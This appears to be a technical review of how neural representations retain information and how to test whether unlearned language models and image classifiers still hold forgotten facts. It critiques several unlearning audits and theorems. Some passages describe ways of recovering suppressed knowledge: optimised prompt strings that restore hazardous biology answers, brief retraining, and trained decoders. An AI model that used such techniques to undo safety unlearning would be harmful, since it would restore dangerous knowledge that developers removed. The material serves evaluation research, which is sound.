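Abrahao also withdrew evidence based on angles. Subtracting the average from each of K vectors makes them add up to zero. If the resulting vectors are also equally long, the average cosine between pairs must be −1/(K−1), however they are arranged. For example, four arrows pointing up, down, left and right have a cosine of −1 for the two opposite pairs and 0 for the other four. The average is −1/3, the same as for four arrows at equal angles to each other. The earlier version had treated an average of −0.10 for ten categories as a sign of collapse because it was close to the ideal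 value of −0.11. The original evidence from image classifiers is not affected, since Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the angles vary from pair to pair.

For the new measurements, Abrahao ran Wikipedia articles through 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The states came from one layer before the last. Abrahao grouped them by the token that actually came next, then grouped tokens with similar mean states into ten categories. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

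Σ nₜσₜ² + Σ nₜ‖mₜ − cₖ‖² + Σ Nₖ‖cₖ − g‖²

Here nₜ is the number of contexts followed by token t, mₜ is their mean state and σₜ² their variance around it. Category k has the mean cₖ and contains Nₖ contexts, and g is the overall mean. The first part is variation among contexts with the same next token, the second is variation between tokens of the same category, and the third is variation between categories. An invented example with one number per state shows how the split works:

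| Next token | Category | States in two contexts | Token mean | Category mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | city | 8 and −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rome | city | 6 and −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday | day | 4 and −6 | −1 | −2 |
| Friday | day | 2 and −8 | −3 | −2 |

Each state lies 5 from its token mean, each token mean 1 from its category mean, and each category mean 2 from the overall mean of 0. The average squares are 25, 1 and 4, so 25/30, or 83 per cent, of the variance lies within tokens. Real models give similar proportions:

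| Model | Within the same next token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the means for each next token lay almost on a single line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size and hardly changed when Abrahao included about 25,000 different next tokens instead of about 500. These models are very far from collapse, since the squared distance between the activations for two contexts with the same next token, such as "Paris", is on average most of what it would be for two contexts chosen at random.

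### A lower bound on the spread

Abrahao argues that some of this spread is unavoidable, and proves it for categories of two tokens. Let q be the average probability of the first token, given that one of the two comes next. Let I be the mutual information between the context and the choice, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and let R be an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. The average squared distance D of the states from their mean then satisfies

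D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

The proof has three steps. If the context is informative about the choice, the probability of the first token must vary across contexts, with a variance of at least q(1 − q)I. That probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the difference between the two scores, so the variance of the score difference must be at least 16 times the variance of the probability. The score difference is a linear function of the state, so it can vary only if the state does, and R limits how much a given change in the state can change the score difference.

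For example, suppose half the contexts make Paris 90 per cent likely and Rome 10 per cent, and the other half the reverse. Then q is 0.5, I is 0.37 nats, and with R = 1 the bound is about 1.5. The score difference must be 2.2 in one half of the contexts and −2.2 in the other, which gives a variance of 4.8, so the bound holds but is loose. In 286 token pairs from four models, the variance of the score difference was typically 21 times the minimum the bound allows. All 286 pairs satisfied the bound, but because the bound is a theorem, this only checks the calculation.

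For larger categories, the bound is a conjecture. Abrahao expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens, too weak to support quantitative conclusions. Even the proved version rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The bound shrinks with the square of R, so a model with long output weights could satisfy it with very little spread. It also applies to a category as a whole, so if the context fully determined the choice of token, all contexts followed by "Paris" could share one state and all contexts followed by "Rome" another without violating it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why there is so much variance among contexts with the same next token.

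### Stored context or noise

Abrahao interprets the variance within tokens as stored context rather than unfinished collapse. In the main test, Abrahao estimated how much information the context gives the model for choosing among the tokens in each category, and compared this with the spread of the states. The spread between tokens of a category increased with this information in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, with rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.85. The relationship held when Abrahao estimated the information from word counts instead of the model's own probabilities. The information estimated from one model also predicted the spread in another in all 12 ordered pairs of models, so the correlation is not just a result of computing both quantities from the same network.

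But the variance between tokens of a category is only 4 to 13 per cent of the total. The much larger variance within tokens showed no consistent relationship with the information. Abrahao presents this as a successful control, because contexts may differ in many ways unrelated to the choice among tokens of one category. That is reasonable, but the claim about stored context still lacks direct support for most of the variance.

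A high share within tokens doesn't require learning either. In OLMo-2, an open model with a billion parameters, the share was 98.8 per cent before training, presumably because the network had not yet learned to group contexts by what follows them. It fell to 72.5 per cent early in training and later rose to 80.3. Over the same period, the share between categories rose from 0.2 to 20.1 per cent, dropped to 8.3 and partly recovered to 10.8. Four of six Pythia models also showed a partial recovery. In the artificial languages of *Structure Before Collapse*, however, the similarities between labels faded and did not return.

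A language model computes its states deterministically, so apart from rounding, all of this variance comes from differences in context. It is still unclear whether the model uses these differences and whether a decoder can read them. The size of the variance can't settle this, because a name could account for almost none of it and still be easy for a decoder to read. A better test would train a decoder on states that share a next token and check which details of the context it recovers. The Rep2Text experiments did not hold the next token fixed, but they recovered about half the words of short texts from last-token states, so at least part of the variance is readable context. Abrahao's main measurements cover only English text and no instruction-tuned models, so the proportions could differ in current assistants.

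### Collapse and injectivity

Neural collapse is compatible with the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that almost every language model gives each prompt its own last-token state. The theorem requires only that the states differ, however slightly, and collapse makes differences smaller without removing them. If all differences within a class become a thousand times smaller while the class means stay where they are, the within-class variability falls by a factor of a million, but an ideal decoder could still tell all the inputs apart in exact arithmetic. In the models that the theorem covers, two inputs' states become identical only in the limit, which no finite amount of training reaches. Many image classifiers use ReLU and fall outside the theorem, so they could in principle give two images exactly the same activations.

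In the language models that Abrahao measured, the differences within a class are not even small, since they account for most of the variance.

How much information small differences carry depends on the noise. If differences of typical size s and noise of typical size n are both normally distributed, one direction of the vector carries

½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

bits. That is 3.3 bits if the differences are ten times as large as the noise, half a bit if they are equally large, and 0.007 bits if they are a tenth as large. A vector with 4,096 independent directions of the last kind could still carry 29 bits in total, enough to specify one arbitrary token from Llama's vocabulary but not two. To recover that token, a decoder would have to combine thousands of differences that are each far too small to read alone.

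## Why a retained question does not show a retained answer

A language model's activations keep nearly all of an ordinary prompt, but this does not show that a model trained to forget a fact still contains it. The activations keep the question, which need not include the answer. Suppose a model learned in training that Ines was born in Porto, and its developers then used unlearning to remove that fact. When a user asks where Ines was born, the activations contain her name and the word "born" because the user typed them. They would contain both even if Ines had never appeared in the training data.

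### The same 8.6 bits in every model

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied unlearning partly with 400 questions about 20 invented authors, taken from a benchmark called TOFU. Let C be one of these questions, drawn at random, S its correct answer, and R = f(C) the last-token state that a model computes from it. Since R depends only on C, it can't reveal more about S than C does. If f is injective, one can also compute C from R, so C can't reveal more about S than R does:

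I(S;C) ≥ I(S;R) ≥ I(S;f⁻¹(R)) = I(S;C)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues used this argument in their work on parts of speech, and concluded that a perfect probe provides insights about language but none about the vectors. By the same reasoning, we would learn about TOFU's fictitious authors from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

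If the 400 questions are equally likely and all have different answers, I(S;C) is log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. The derivation uses no property of the weights except injectivity, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers untrained models too. The original model, the unlearned model and a model that never saw the authors therefore all have the same mutual information. They differ only for a reader who doesn't already have the answers:

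| Model | Bits for a reader with all 400 answers | Bits for a reader with none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | up to 8.6 |
| Unlearned | 8.6 | unknown |
| Never trained on the authors | 8.6 | about 0 |

Mutual information corresponds to the middle column, because it counts anything a reader could learn by working out the question from the state and looking up the answer. Unlearning concerns the last column. In theory the output probabilities also determine the prompt, so they carry 8.6 bits about the answer, even in a model whose most likely reply is always "I don't know".

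The problem affects at least one proposed audit. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) measure how much the activations reveal about whether an input belongs to the forget set. They call the part of this information that the original and unlearned models share "residual knowledge", and say that confidence in the unlearning increases as it approaches zero. But membership in the forget set is a property of the input. If half the test questions come from the forget set, membership carries 1 bit of information, which the question alone determines, and an unlimited reader can recover it from the activations of any injective model.

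Goel and colleagues use logistic regression, a very limited classifier, but even that might identify the forget set by the author names in it. If so, a model could score zero only if its states no longer let a linear classifier separate those names, which requires more than forgetting the facts. But their score correlates with vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct forgotten text, so it probably reflects some stored knowledge too. Computing it for a model that never saw the forget set would show how much of the score comes from the questions.

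### An output layer that ignores the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues offer a theorem to support the view that unlearned models only appear to forget. The context C, which is the prompt plus any part of the response already written, determines the final hidden state R. The output layer turns R into one score for each possible next token, V = WR + b, and the model samples the next token Z according to these scores.

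Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the scores are x + 5y for Porto, 5y for Lisbon and −x + 5y for Faro. Raising y from 0 to 3 adds 15 to all three scores, so the probabilities stay the same. So y could encode Ines's birthplace without affecting the output.

More generally, a direction v is ε-insensitive if moving the state by one unit along v changes all scores by the same amount, to within ε. In the example, ε is 0 for the direction of y. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the state into

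R = r₀ + (μ + ζ)v + ξ

where r₀ is the average state, μ the average position along v for a given answer S, ζ the remaining variation along v, and ξ everything perpendicular to v. They assume that ζ and ξ are independent of both the context and the answer, and that ζ is normally distributed with variance τ². Theorem 1 then states, in nats, that

I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)  and  I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

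Here N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals the variance of μ if μ is normally distributed. In that case, the first bound has the same form as the formula for the information in one noisy direction of a vector. The first bound doesn't depend on the output layer, but the second shrinks to zero as ε does. An unlearning method could therefore suppress the output by making W insensitive to v, while leaving the state as informative as before.

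An output of zero doesn't imply that the underlying state was erased. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example in a small artificial network. The output for a suppressed feature was zero because the feature's score fell below the threshold of a ReLU. The score itself remained useful, and resetting a single bias to its value from before the suppression partly exposed it. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

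The theorem does not prove that the answer came from the weights. Its two bounds aren't comparable, because only the second holds the context fixed. In a network without noise, the context determines the state, and the sampling of the next token doesn't depend on which answer is correct. I(S;Z|C) is therefore zero for every output layer, even in an original model that answers all 400 questions correctly. The first quantity, I(S;R), is 8.6 bits whether or not the model ever learned the answers, and it also becomes zero if the context is fixed, since I(S;R|C) = 0.

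The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. In a deterministic network, the context fixes the state completely, so ζ can't vary independently of it. If there are only 400 possible answers, μ takes at most 400 values. A variable with finitely many values has zero entropy power, so the first bound shows only that the information is at least zero. The Porto and Lisbon example proves the main point about silent outputs without any of these assumptions.

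*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that an unlearned classifier can give the same output on every example as a model retrained without the forget set, even though their last-layer features differ. But a difference in features doesn't necessarily mean that any knowledge of the forget set remains. For example, doubling every last-layer feature of the retrained model and halving its output-layer weights changes its features but not its outputs, and adds no knowledge. Yong and colleagues avoid this particular problem by using a similarity measure that ignores such changes of scale.

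### Varying the fact instead of the question

Mutual information can distinguish forgetting from ignorance if the question stays fixed and the fact varies. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Imagine that a coin flip had decided between 1948 and 1949 before anyone wrote the training data. Let Y be the result, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

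I(U(θ);Y) = 0

so that nobody could tell from the unlearned weights how the coin had landed. Deeb and Roger apply this only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

Because the question is the same whatever the value of Y, the state depends on Y only through the weights and can't contain more information about Y than they do. The states of a model that never learned the year therefore contain 0 bits about Y, while the original model's states can contain up to 1 bit.

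Requiring the mutual information to be zero is very strict. Some methods unlearn a fact by training the model to give the correct answer a lower probability. If the correct answer is 1948 and the model gives it a much lower probability than the years around it, someone who compares the probabilities can infer the answer. The mutual information is then not zero, although an ordinary user would learn nothing.

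It is also impractical to measure directly, because that would require training many models in each of the two worlds. Instead, Deeb and Roger use many independent facts in one model. If the birth years of several hundred invented people are random, each person is like a separate flip of the coin. Deeb and Roger split the facts into a set T, which the tester may use, and a set V, which the tester has to recover. Knowing T doesn't help the tester guess V, so a tester who recovers V must have got it from the model.

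### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to rule out every source of the answer other than the weights. One obvious source is the decoder, which succeeds on any model if it has enough computing power and all 400 answers. The test therefore has to limit both what the decoder can compute and what it has learned. Usable information, or V-information, formalises the limit on computation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) adds the limit on learning by measuring how much information a decoder can extract after learning from a limited amount of data. Under that measure, processing can increase the information about an answer.

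Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output matrix for each layer, so that the decoder could write an answer instead of choosing among options. In Llama 2 7B, one of the models they tested, each matrix has about 131 million entries. That is more than enough to memorise a few hundred answers, so they trained each matrix on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested it on the rest.

Testing on different questions is not enough if the answers are related. The 400 TOFU questions cover only 20 authors, so a random split puts almost every author in both the training and test sets. A decoder that learns from one question that Ines writes in Portuguese can then make a good guess at her birthplace. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice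 questions based on TOFU. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions improved significantly. The improvement must have come from regularities in the questions, since Phi-1.5 could not have learned the other answers before fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger checked their random birthdays in the same way. A model that had learned none of them reached at most 31.2 per cent on V after training on T, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. The difference is only slightly more than their 5.5-point margin of error, and 31.2 was the best result they could get, which favours lucky runs. The facts therefore seem close to independent.

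A prompt can also supply answers. One attack on unlearned models searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before each question, makes them answer questions about dangerous biology. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to specify the answers to 55 per cent of the nearly 1,300 test questions, which would take about 1,430 bits. The calculation does not show that the string contains those answers. The researchers also optimised a string on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that they had trained on the test questions. Adding this string to the ordinary model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They take this as evidence that prompts can inject knowledge, though some of the gain could come from the ordinary model making better use of knowledge it already had.

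Because it is hard to exclude all such sources, a fair test also needs a comparison model trained without the forget set. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds. They transferred bird-specific features from the original model to the middle layers of the unlearned one, with the difference between the two models amplified tenfold, and checked whether the unlearned model recognised birds again. It did for most unlearning methods, but so did a control that they had retrained without the bird photographs. The control's accuracy on birds rose from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the layer.

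Jang and colleagues conclude that the control still had features of birds from its pretraining on a much larger image collection. The transferred features may also have contained the answer. In either case, a high score after this intervention is not evidence that unlearning failed to remove what the model had learned from the bird photographs. A comparison model must therefore be trained without the relevant content at every stage, not just the last.

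Training is random, so comparing an unlearned model with a single retrained model may be misleading. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models, and the average similarity between their features on the forgotten class was only 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. An unlearned model counts as inconsistent with retraining only if it falls outside the range of these ten. Similarity to the original model is weaker evidence. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that unlearned image models were closer to the original than to a retrained one, but unlearning starts from the original's weights, so some of the resemblance may be unrelated to the forgotten content.

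Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to build the comparison into the measurement. They count only the usable information that a representation adds to a baseline. If R₀ is the state of a comparison model and R that of the unlearned model, this is

Hᵥ(S|R₀) − Hᵥ(S|R₀,R)

with Hᵥ as in the definition of usable information. Both decoders have access to the question through R₀. If the test facts are independent of the training facts, a clearer version of the question in R won't help with the answer, so any improvement has to come from the unlearned model's weights.

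Finally, the prompt must not contain the answer. *Hidden not Deleted* recommends testing on inputs where the target is absent. This is difficult for image classifiers because the target is visible in the image. A decoder trained on other photographs could learn to recognise birds from the features of a model that never learned the class. Language models have the same problem when a question lists four options, because the states will contain the text of the correct one. Such questions can still test whether a decoder picks the right option more often than it does with the comparison model, but a decoder that only reproduces the text of that option may have copied it from the prompt.

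### Three standards for "gone"

Claims that unlearned content is gone can mean at least three things:

| Standard | The test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from outputs | The model does not give the answer, however a user asks | Answers that the output layer ignores |
| Unreadable in activations | A given kind of decoder, trained on other facts, does no better than on the comparison model | Answers that a stronger decoder could read, or that the prompt does not bring into the activations |
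| No easier to relearn | Brief retraining brings back no more than it teaches a model that never learned the facts | Facts hidden separately, so that retraining on some does not expose others |

Even the first standard depends on how the model is tested. Feng and colleagues found that the assessment of an unlearning method could change depending on whether the model had to pick a letter or write out the answer, and they recommend reporting results for several formats.

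The second standard can fail to detect knowledge that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models treated with one popular unlearning method, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the forgotten information from those models. Such prompts presumably trigger computations that the prompts used for probing do not, so the answer appears in the activations only when the model is given the carefully written prompts.

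The third test needs a comparison model. If an unlearned model can answer again after 50 training steps, the steps may have exposed hidden knowledge or retaught the facts. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time. Their split of the facts into T and V largely avoids this problem, because training on T can't teach the independent facts in V. Some methods also slow fine-tuning without removing anything, so evaluators have to try many learning rates before concluding that a fact is hard to relearn.

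With the same training and test facts, each standard is in principle stricter than the one before. A model that writes the answer also fails the second standard, because its own output layer is a decoder that can read the answer from the last layer's states. Training a new output matrix on some facts to read others from the last layer is a relearning test with the rest of the model frozen. Retraining all the weights should recover at least as much, if it finds a good solution.

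A model could meet all three standards and still fail Deeb and Roger's condition that nothing about the fact can be learned from the weights. They acknowledge that making dangerous knowledge hard enough to access may be sufficient for safety. The first standard may be adequate for a developer who controls the weights and worries about users' prompts, if it holds up against determined attempts to break it. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and only the third standard addresses that risk.

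## Tests of what unlearned models still hold inside

Most unlearning methods train a model to change its answers, and its hidden states change only as a side effect. Researchers test what remains by training decoders on those states or by briefly retraining the model to see whether the forgotten material returns. The two tests sometimes give different results, partly because unlearning methods differ in which parts of the model they change.

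### How the methods act

The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which reverses training by raising the loss on the forget set, making the forgotten answers less likely. The loss has no maximum, because an answer can always become less likely, so gradient ascent keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied gradient ascent to Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 191 to 10,198. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the loss on the forget set too, but also lowers it on a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep.

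NPO (negative preference optimisation) pushes less hard as the answer becomes less likely. Let r be the log probability of the answer under the current model minus its log probability under the original. NPO minimises

−(2/β) ln σ(−βr)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to r is 2σ(βr). At the start r is 0 and the slope is 1, as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.24 at r = −20 and to 0.01 at r = −50, so the pressure on an answer that has already become very unlikely almost stops. In the Pythia test, NPO raised perplexity only to 491.

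RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains on hidden states instead. At a chosen layer, it moves the states of texts on the unwanted topic towards a fixed random vector and keeps the states of other texts close to their original values. The later layers then receive states they were not trained to use. A decoder trained on the original model's states would fail too, but one trained on the new states might succeed if different questions still produce states that differ enough.

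LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from 2023, comes with an exact guarantee. It makes the smallest linear change to the states, measured by average squared distance, that gives every class of input the same mean state. The classes could be "from the forget set" and "not from the forget set". Suppose class z has probability p_z, all classes share the mean m, and ℓ is a convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression. For any linear classifier with weights W and b,

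E[ℓ(Wh + b, z)] ≥ Σ p_z ℓ(Wm + b, z)

because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that ignores h and always gives the same scores. No linear classifier can therefore do better than one that never sees the state.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If an activation were −1 or 1 equally often on forget-set texts and 0 on all other texts, both means would be 0, but squaring the activation would separate the classes perfectly. The network's next MLP could do the same. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the means, and it requires a property that can be labelled in advance. Rupa and Andy argue that memorisation cannot be labelled in advance.

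### A text decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their decoders on models that had unlearned material from three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors. In MUSE, the model has to continue BBC news articles and answer questions about them. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and the researchers used its biology questions without the answer options, so the model had to write an answer. Each layer's decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's own output matrix.

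The researchers present this as a stronger test than linear probing, although the decoder is itself linear in the state. Its advantage is that it generates free-form text, with each token fed back into the model as input. The frozen layers can then process the partial answer before the decoder chooses the next token.

One MUSE question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama 2 7B model treated with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The decoder also gave the right year in models treated with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and with SAM, a version designed to withstand retraining. But the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that was never trained on the article might also have got the year right.

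On TOFU, models unlearned with almost all methods leaked more from their hidden layers than in their answers. On MUSE, decoders at several layers reproduced much more of the articles than the models' own outputs did, while for the questions the gap appeared in the final layers. The WMDP results depended heavily on the form of the answer. The RMU model had the lowest accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions (31.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO), and earlier linear probes had found little in its hidden states. But when the decoder could write freely, it recovered more from the RMU model than from the others.

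These experiments lack the most important control, a model trained without the forget set. For TOFU, this would have taken little compute, because the authors in its questions are fictional and the original model learned about them only in fine-tuning. Reisizadeh and colleagues also don't state whether they kept all questions about each author on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the decoder could have guessed some answers from related questions in its training data. The test sets are also small. They hold 20 per cent of the questions, which is 80 for TOFU and 20 for MUSE. With 80 questions, a score of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

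The models' own answers also leaked information. Before unlearning, 26.7 per cent of the original TOFU model's answers implied the correct one, as judged by a separate language model, and 18.6 per cent still did after NPO. With up to 64 sampled answers per question, leakage was 84.3 per cent before unlearning and 75.9 per cent after NPO. Much of the knowledge was evidently still accessible without a decoder, although some correct answers in 64 attempts could be lucky guesses. The experiments show that a newly trained output layer gets more answers right than the unlearned model's own, but without the missing control, we can't tell how many of those additional answers came from stored knowledge.

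### Training a model against its decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It trains decoders at four layers to predict the forget set, then changes the model so that even the best decoders do badly. The objective is

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average decoder loss

with NPO as the forget loss. The minus sign rewards the model when the decoders fail. Training took two to three times as long as NPO and needed up to 50 per cent more memory.

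To test PARS, the researchers retrained each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The table gives scores before and after this retraining. Higher scores mean more of the forgotten content is present.

| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE articles | MUSE questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
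| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS has the lowest MUSE scores after retraining, but its advantage is smaller than the paper's text states. The text reports scores 61 and 19 per cent lower than SAM's. In the paper's table, they are 35 per cent lower for articles (26.8 against 41.3) and 10 per cent lower for questions (45.3 against 50.1). The text also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7 per cent reduction in leakage over 64 samples. In the table, 13.0 per cent of answers still implied the correct one, and leakage fell by 13 per cent, from 84.3 to 73.7 per cent. PARS and NPO had the same TOFU score after retraining.

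The table also shows a problem with the retraining test. After retraining, the GradDiff and SimNPO models reproduced the articles better than the original model had, so retraining must have taught them text that the original could not reproduce, as well as bringing back whatever had survived. Retraining a model that had never seen the articles would have provided the necessary baseline.

The same baseline would help in interpreting the scores before retraining. A score of 0.0 for continuing an article is probably lower than a model that had never seen it would get, because two English news texts nearly always share some common words. PARS produces a more extreme result on TOFU, in a membership test that takes the least likely 40 per cent of a text's tokens and measures how far their log probabilities fall below the value expected from the model's own predictions. The average was −1.8 for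 the original model, between −3 and −7 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower value as better forgetting. But unfamiliarity alone would not make a text that improbable, so an outsider might use the score to identify what the developers had tried to remove.

Training a model against one decoder can also make the next decoder's results misleading. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M so that memorised and ordinary texts would have the same position along the direction a linear probe had used to separate them. When they fitted a new probe to some of the texts and tested it on the others, its accuracy at the last layer was 0 per cent. Reversing its answers would classify every text correctly, so an auditor who recorded this as complete erasure would be wrong. The training had also constrained only the last token's state, and probes on the average state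 over all positions still reached accuracies of 91 to 96 per cent in the middle layers.

### Classes that a network has never seen

With image classifiers, researchers can much more easily obtain a network that never learned the forgotten content, because they can retrain one without the photographs of a class. Yong and colleagues did this for the airplane class in CIFAR-10. They also applied several unlearning methods to the original network, then trained a linear probe on each network's last-layer features, using labelled images of all ten classes.

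Six unlearning methods reduced the networks' own accuracy on airplanes to almost zero. The probes' accuracy on airplanes ranged from 46 to 83 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the original network. But the probe also scored 45 per cent on the retrained network, which had never learned to classify airplanes, because features learned from ships, trucks and birds also help to recognise airplanes. The lowest score after unlearning, 46 per cent for SCRUB, is therefore no sign that the network retained the class. POUR-P had the highest score, 83 per cent, although it edits the last-layer features specifically to erase the class from them.

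*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of comparison on more datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on the forgotten classes. After unlearning, the networks' own accuracy on these classes was at most 5.5 per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
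| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

The random-label method trains the network to give the forgotten images arbitrary labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. SCRUB trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original network's on the forgotten images and match them on the rest. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten images.

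A probe reached 79 per cent accuracy on a single forgotten class of CIFAR-100, but this is weak evidence of retention. The probe was more accurate on networks that had never learned the class than on either the unlearned or the original network. The evidence is much stronger when many classes are missing. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of labelled photographs, the probes reached 55 to 58 per cent after unlearning 20 classes but only 30 per cent after retraining without them. One likely reason is that the probe also has to tell the 20 classes apart, and features learned from the remaining classes help less with that.

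Gao and colleagues trace the retention to the output layer. After unlearning, the output weights for the retained classes still pointed in the same direction as those classes' mean features, as they do under neural collapse, but the weights for the forgotten class no longer matched its features. They got comparable accuracy on forgotten and retained classes by changing only the output layer. They therefore propose fixing each class's weights to its mean feature, so that unlearning has to change the features.

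Other tests give the decoder less to learn from. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) averages the features of a few images from the forgotten class and checks whether other images of that class lie close to the average. It also retrains the output layer on retained classes only. If the network then recognises the forgotten class again, that ability can't have come from the new training labels. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe and relearning results separately for each forgotten class and finds that some classes are easier to recover than others, so a result for airplanes alone may not apply to other classes.

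Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, test whether a network has forgotten a set of images without using class labels or a retrained network. They split the set in half and measure the statistical dependence between the two halves' activations. Images used in training should show more dependence than images the network has never seen, because they helped to shape the same weights. The researchers compare the result for the forgotten set with results for one set known to be in the training data and another known not to be. They checked the method on retrained networks, for which the right answer is known. With 2,000 images and a ResNet-18, it distinguished training sets from unseen sets with an F1 score between 0.85 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. With 400 images and a simpler network, the score was between 0.45 and 0.72. The method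 is meant for random samples of the training data. A whole class would differ from the comparison sets in content, which could affect the result regardless of training.

### Recognising a text and reciting it

In a language model, evidence that a text was in the training data is different from the ability to continue it. Rupa and Andy separated the two in Pythia-70M, which can recite the opening of the MIT software licence and similar passages. They paired each memorised passage with a paraphrase the model had not memorised. They then trained a linear probe on all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning to recognise a particular text. To control for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a second probe that had to tell one paraphrase from another.

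The difference between the two accuracies was largest after the fourth of six layers, at 64 percentage points. The researchers then removed the direction w that the probe used,

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where w has length 1. At that layer the difference fell to 16 points, but the model went on reciting. The probability of each memorised token fell by an average of 5 to 11 per cent, depending on the passage. By the last layer part of the signal had returned, and the average over all layers was 19 points, compared with 32 before the intervention.

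The sign of memorisation that a probe reads can therefore disappear from a layer while the memorised text stays available. The sign partly returns in later layers because removing one direction leaves almost all of the passage's wording in the states, so those layers can recognise the passage again using their weights. The probe detects that the model has memorised the passage in its input, but it doesn't reveal the words that come next.

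Some of the signal does not come from memorisation. In a copy of the model with random weights, the average difference was 19 points, about three fifths of the trained model's 32. The random model's difference was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, so the later layers give better evidence. The sample is also very small, as only seven passages passed the screening, most of them software licences or snippets of code.

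The comparison of unlearning methods on Pythia is hard to interpret. At the last layer, the probe was 92.9 per cent accurate both before unlearning and after gradient ascent, NPO and training to refuse. After RMU it was 85.7 per cent. Rupa and Andy take this as evidence that the methods do not reach the stored text. But when they shuffled the labels and took the best result from five layers, the probe reached 92.9 per cent in about one run in 20. With so few passages, the test can also miss a considerable loss of information.

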